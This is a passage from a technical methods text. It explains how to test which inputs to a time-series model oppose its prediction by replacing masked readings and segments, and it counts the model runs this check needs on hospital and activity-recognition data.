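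Whether a contribution is small should be judged against a reference, such as the contribution of the strongest input that the mask kept. The sum also grows with the length of the list. A thousand readings that each move the score by 0.005 add up to 5, though none of them matters much individually, so it helps to check whether a few large contributions make up most of the total.

Step 5 detects signs that depend on other inputs. In the model $2a + 2b - 3ab$, each input has a contribution of −1, so replacing both should raise the score by 2 if their effects were independent. Instead, the score falls from 1 to 0. A practitioner should then report that the inputs interact, and not call either one opposing without saying which other inputs were present.

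If an input keeps its sign under the second replacement value, the claim that it opposes the prediction is better supported. If the sign flips, the claim holds only for a named comparison, such as "compared with an average patient". If the effect disappears, the second value may be too close to the real reading. For a mask with learned replacements, using the network's values tests what the mask was fitted to do, and using a fixed value such as the average tests whether the network was supplying the missing information.

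Testing whole segments helps when readings duplicate each other. If a six-hour segment has an effect but its single readings don't, each reading's information was also available from its neighbours. If single readings have large effects with opposite signs but the segment has a small one, the signs may come from combinations that never occur in real data, as with $3x_2 - 2x_1$, or the segment may contain real evidence on both sides. A segment's contribution can't be assigned to particular readings within it. Deng and colleagues point out the same limit for images, where replacing a patch gives every pixel in it the same score.

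#### What the check costs

With $n$ listed inputs, steps 1 to 4 run the model $n + 2$ times, once for the original input, once for each single replacement and once for the group. Step 5 adds one more run. None of these runs needs gradients, and the software can process many altered copies at once.

For a hospital patient with 1,536 readings, a mask that keeps 10% leaves 1,382 on the list, so the first pass takes 1,385 runs. A second replacement value adds 1,384, because the original output is already available. Cutting each of the 32 variables into six-hour segments gives at most 256 segments, and testing them with both replacement values adds about 500 runs, for a total of roughly 3,300 per patient. The activity-recognition data has 600 time steps and 17 variables, so one pass with a similar mask takes about 9,200 runs.

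A shorter version would calculate IG first and replace only the 50 listed readings with the largest absolute scores, which takes 53 runs plus the computation for IG. It should find most strong opposing inputs in a model that is close to additive. It can miss an input like $a$ in the $-3a^2b$ example, whose IG score is zero, so finding no opposing inputs with the short version is weaker evidence than finding none with the full list.
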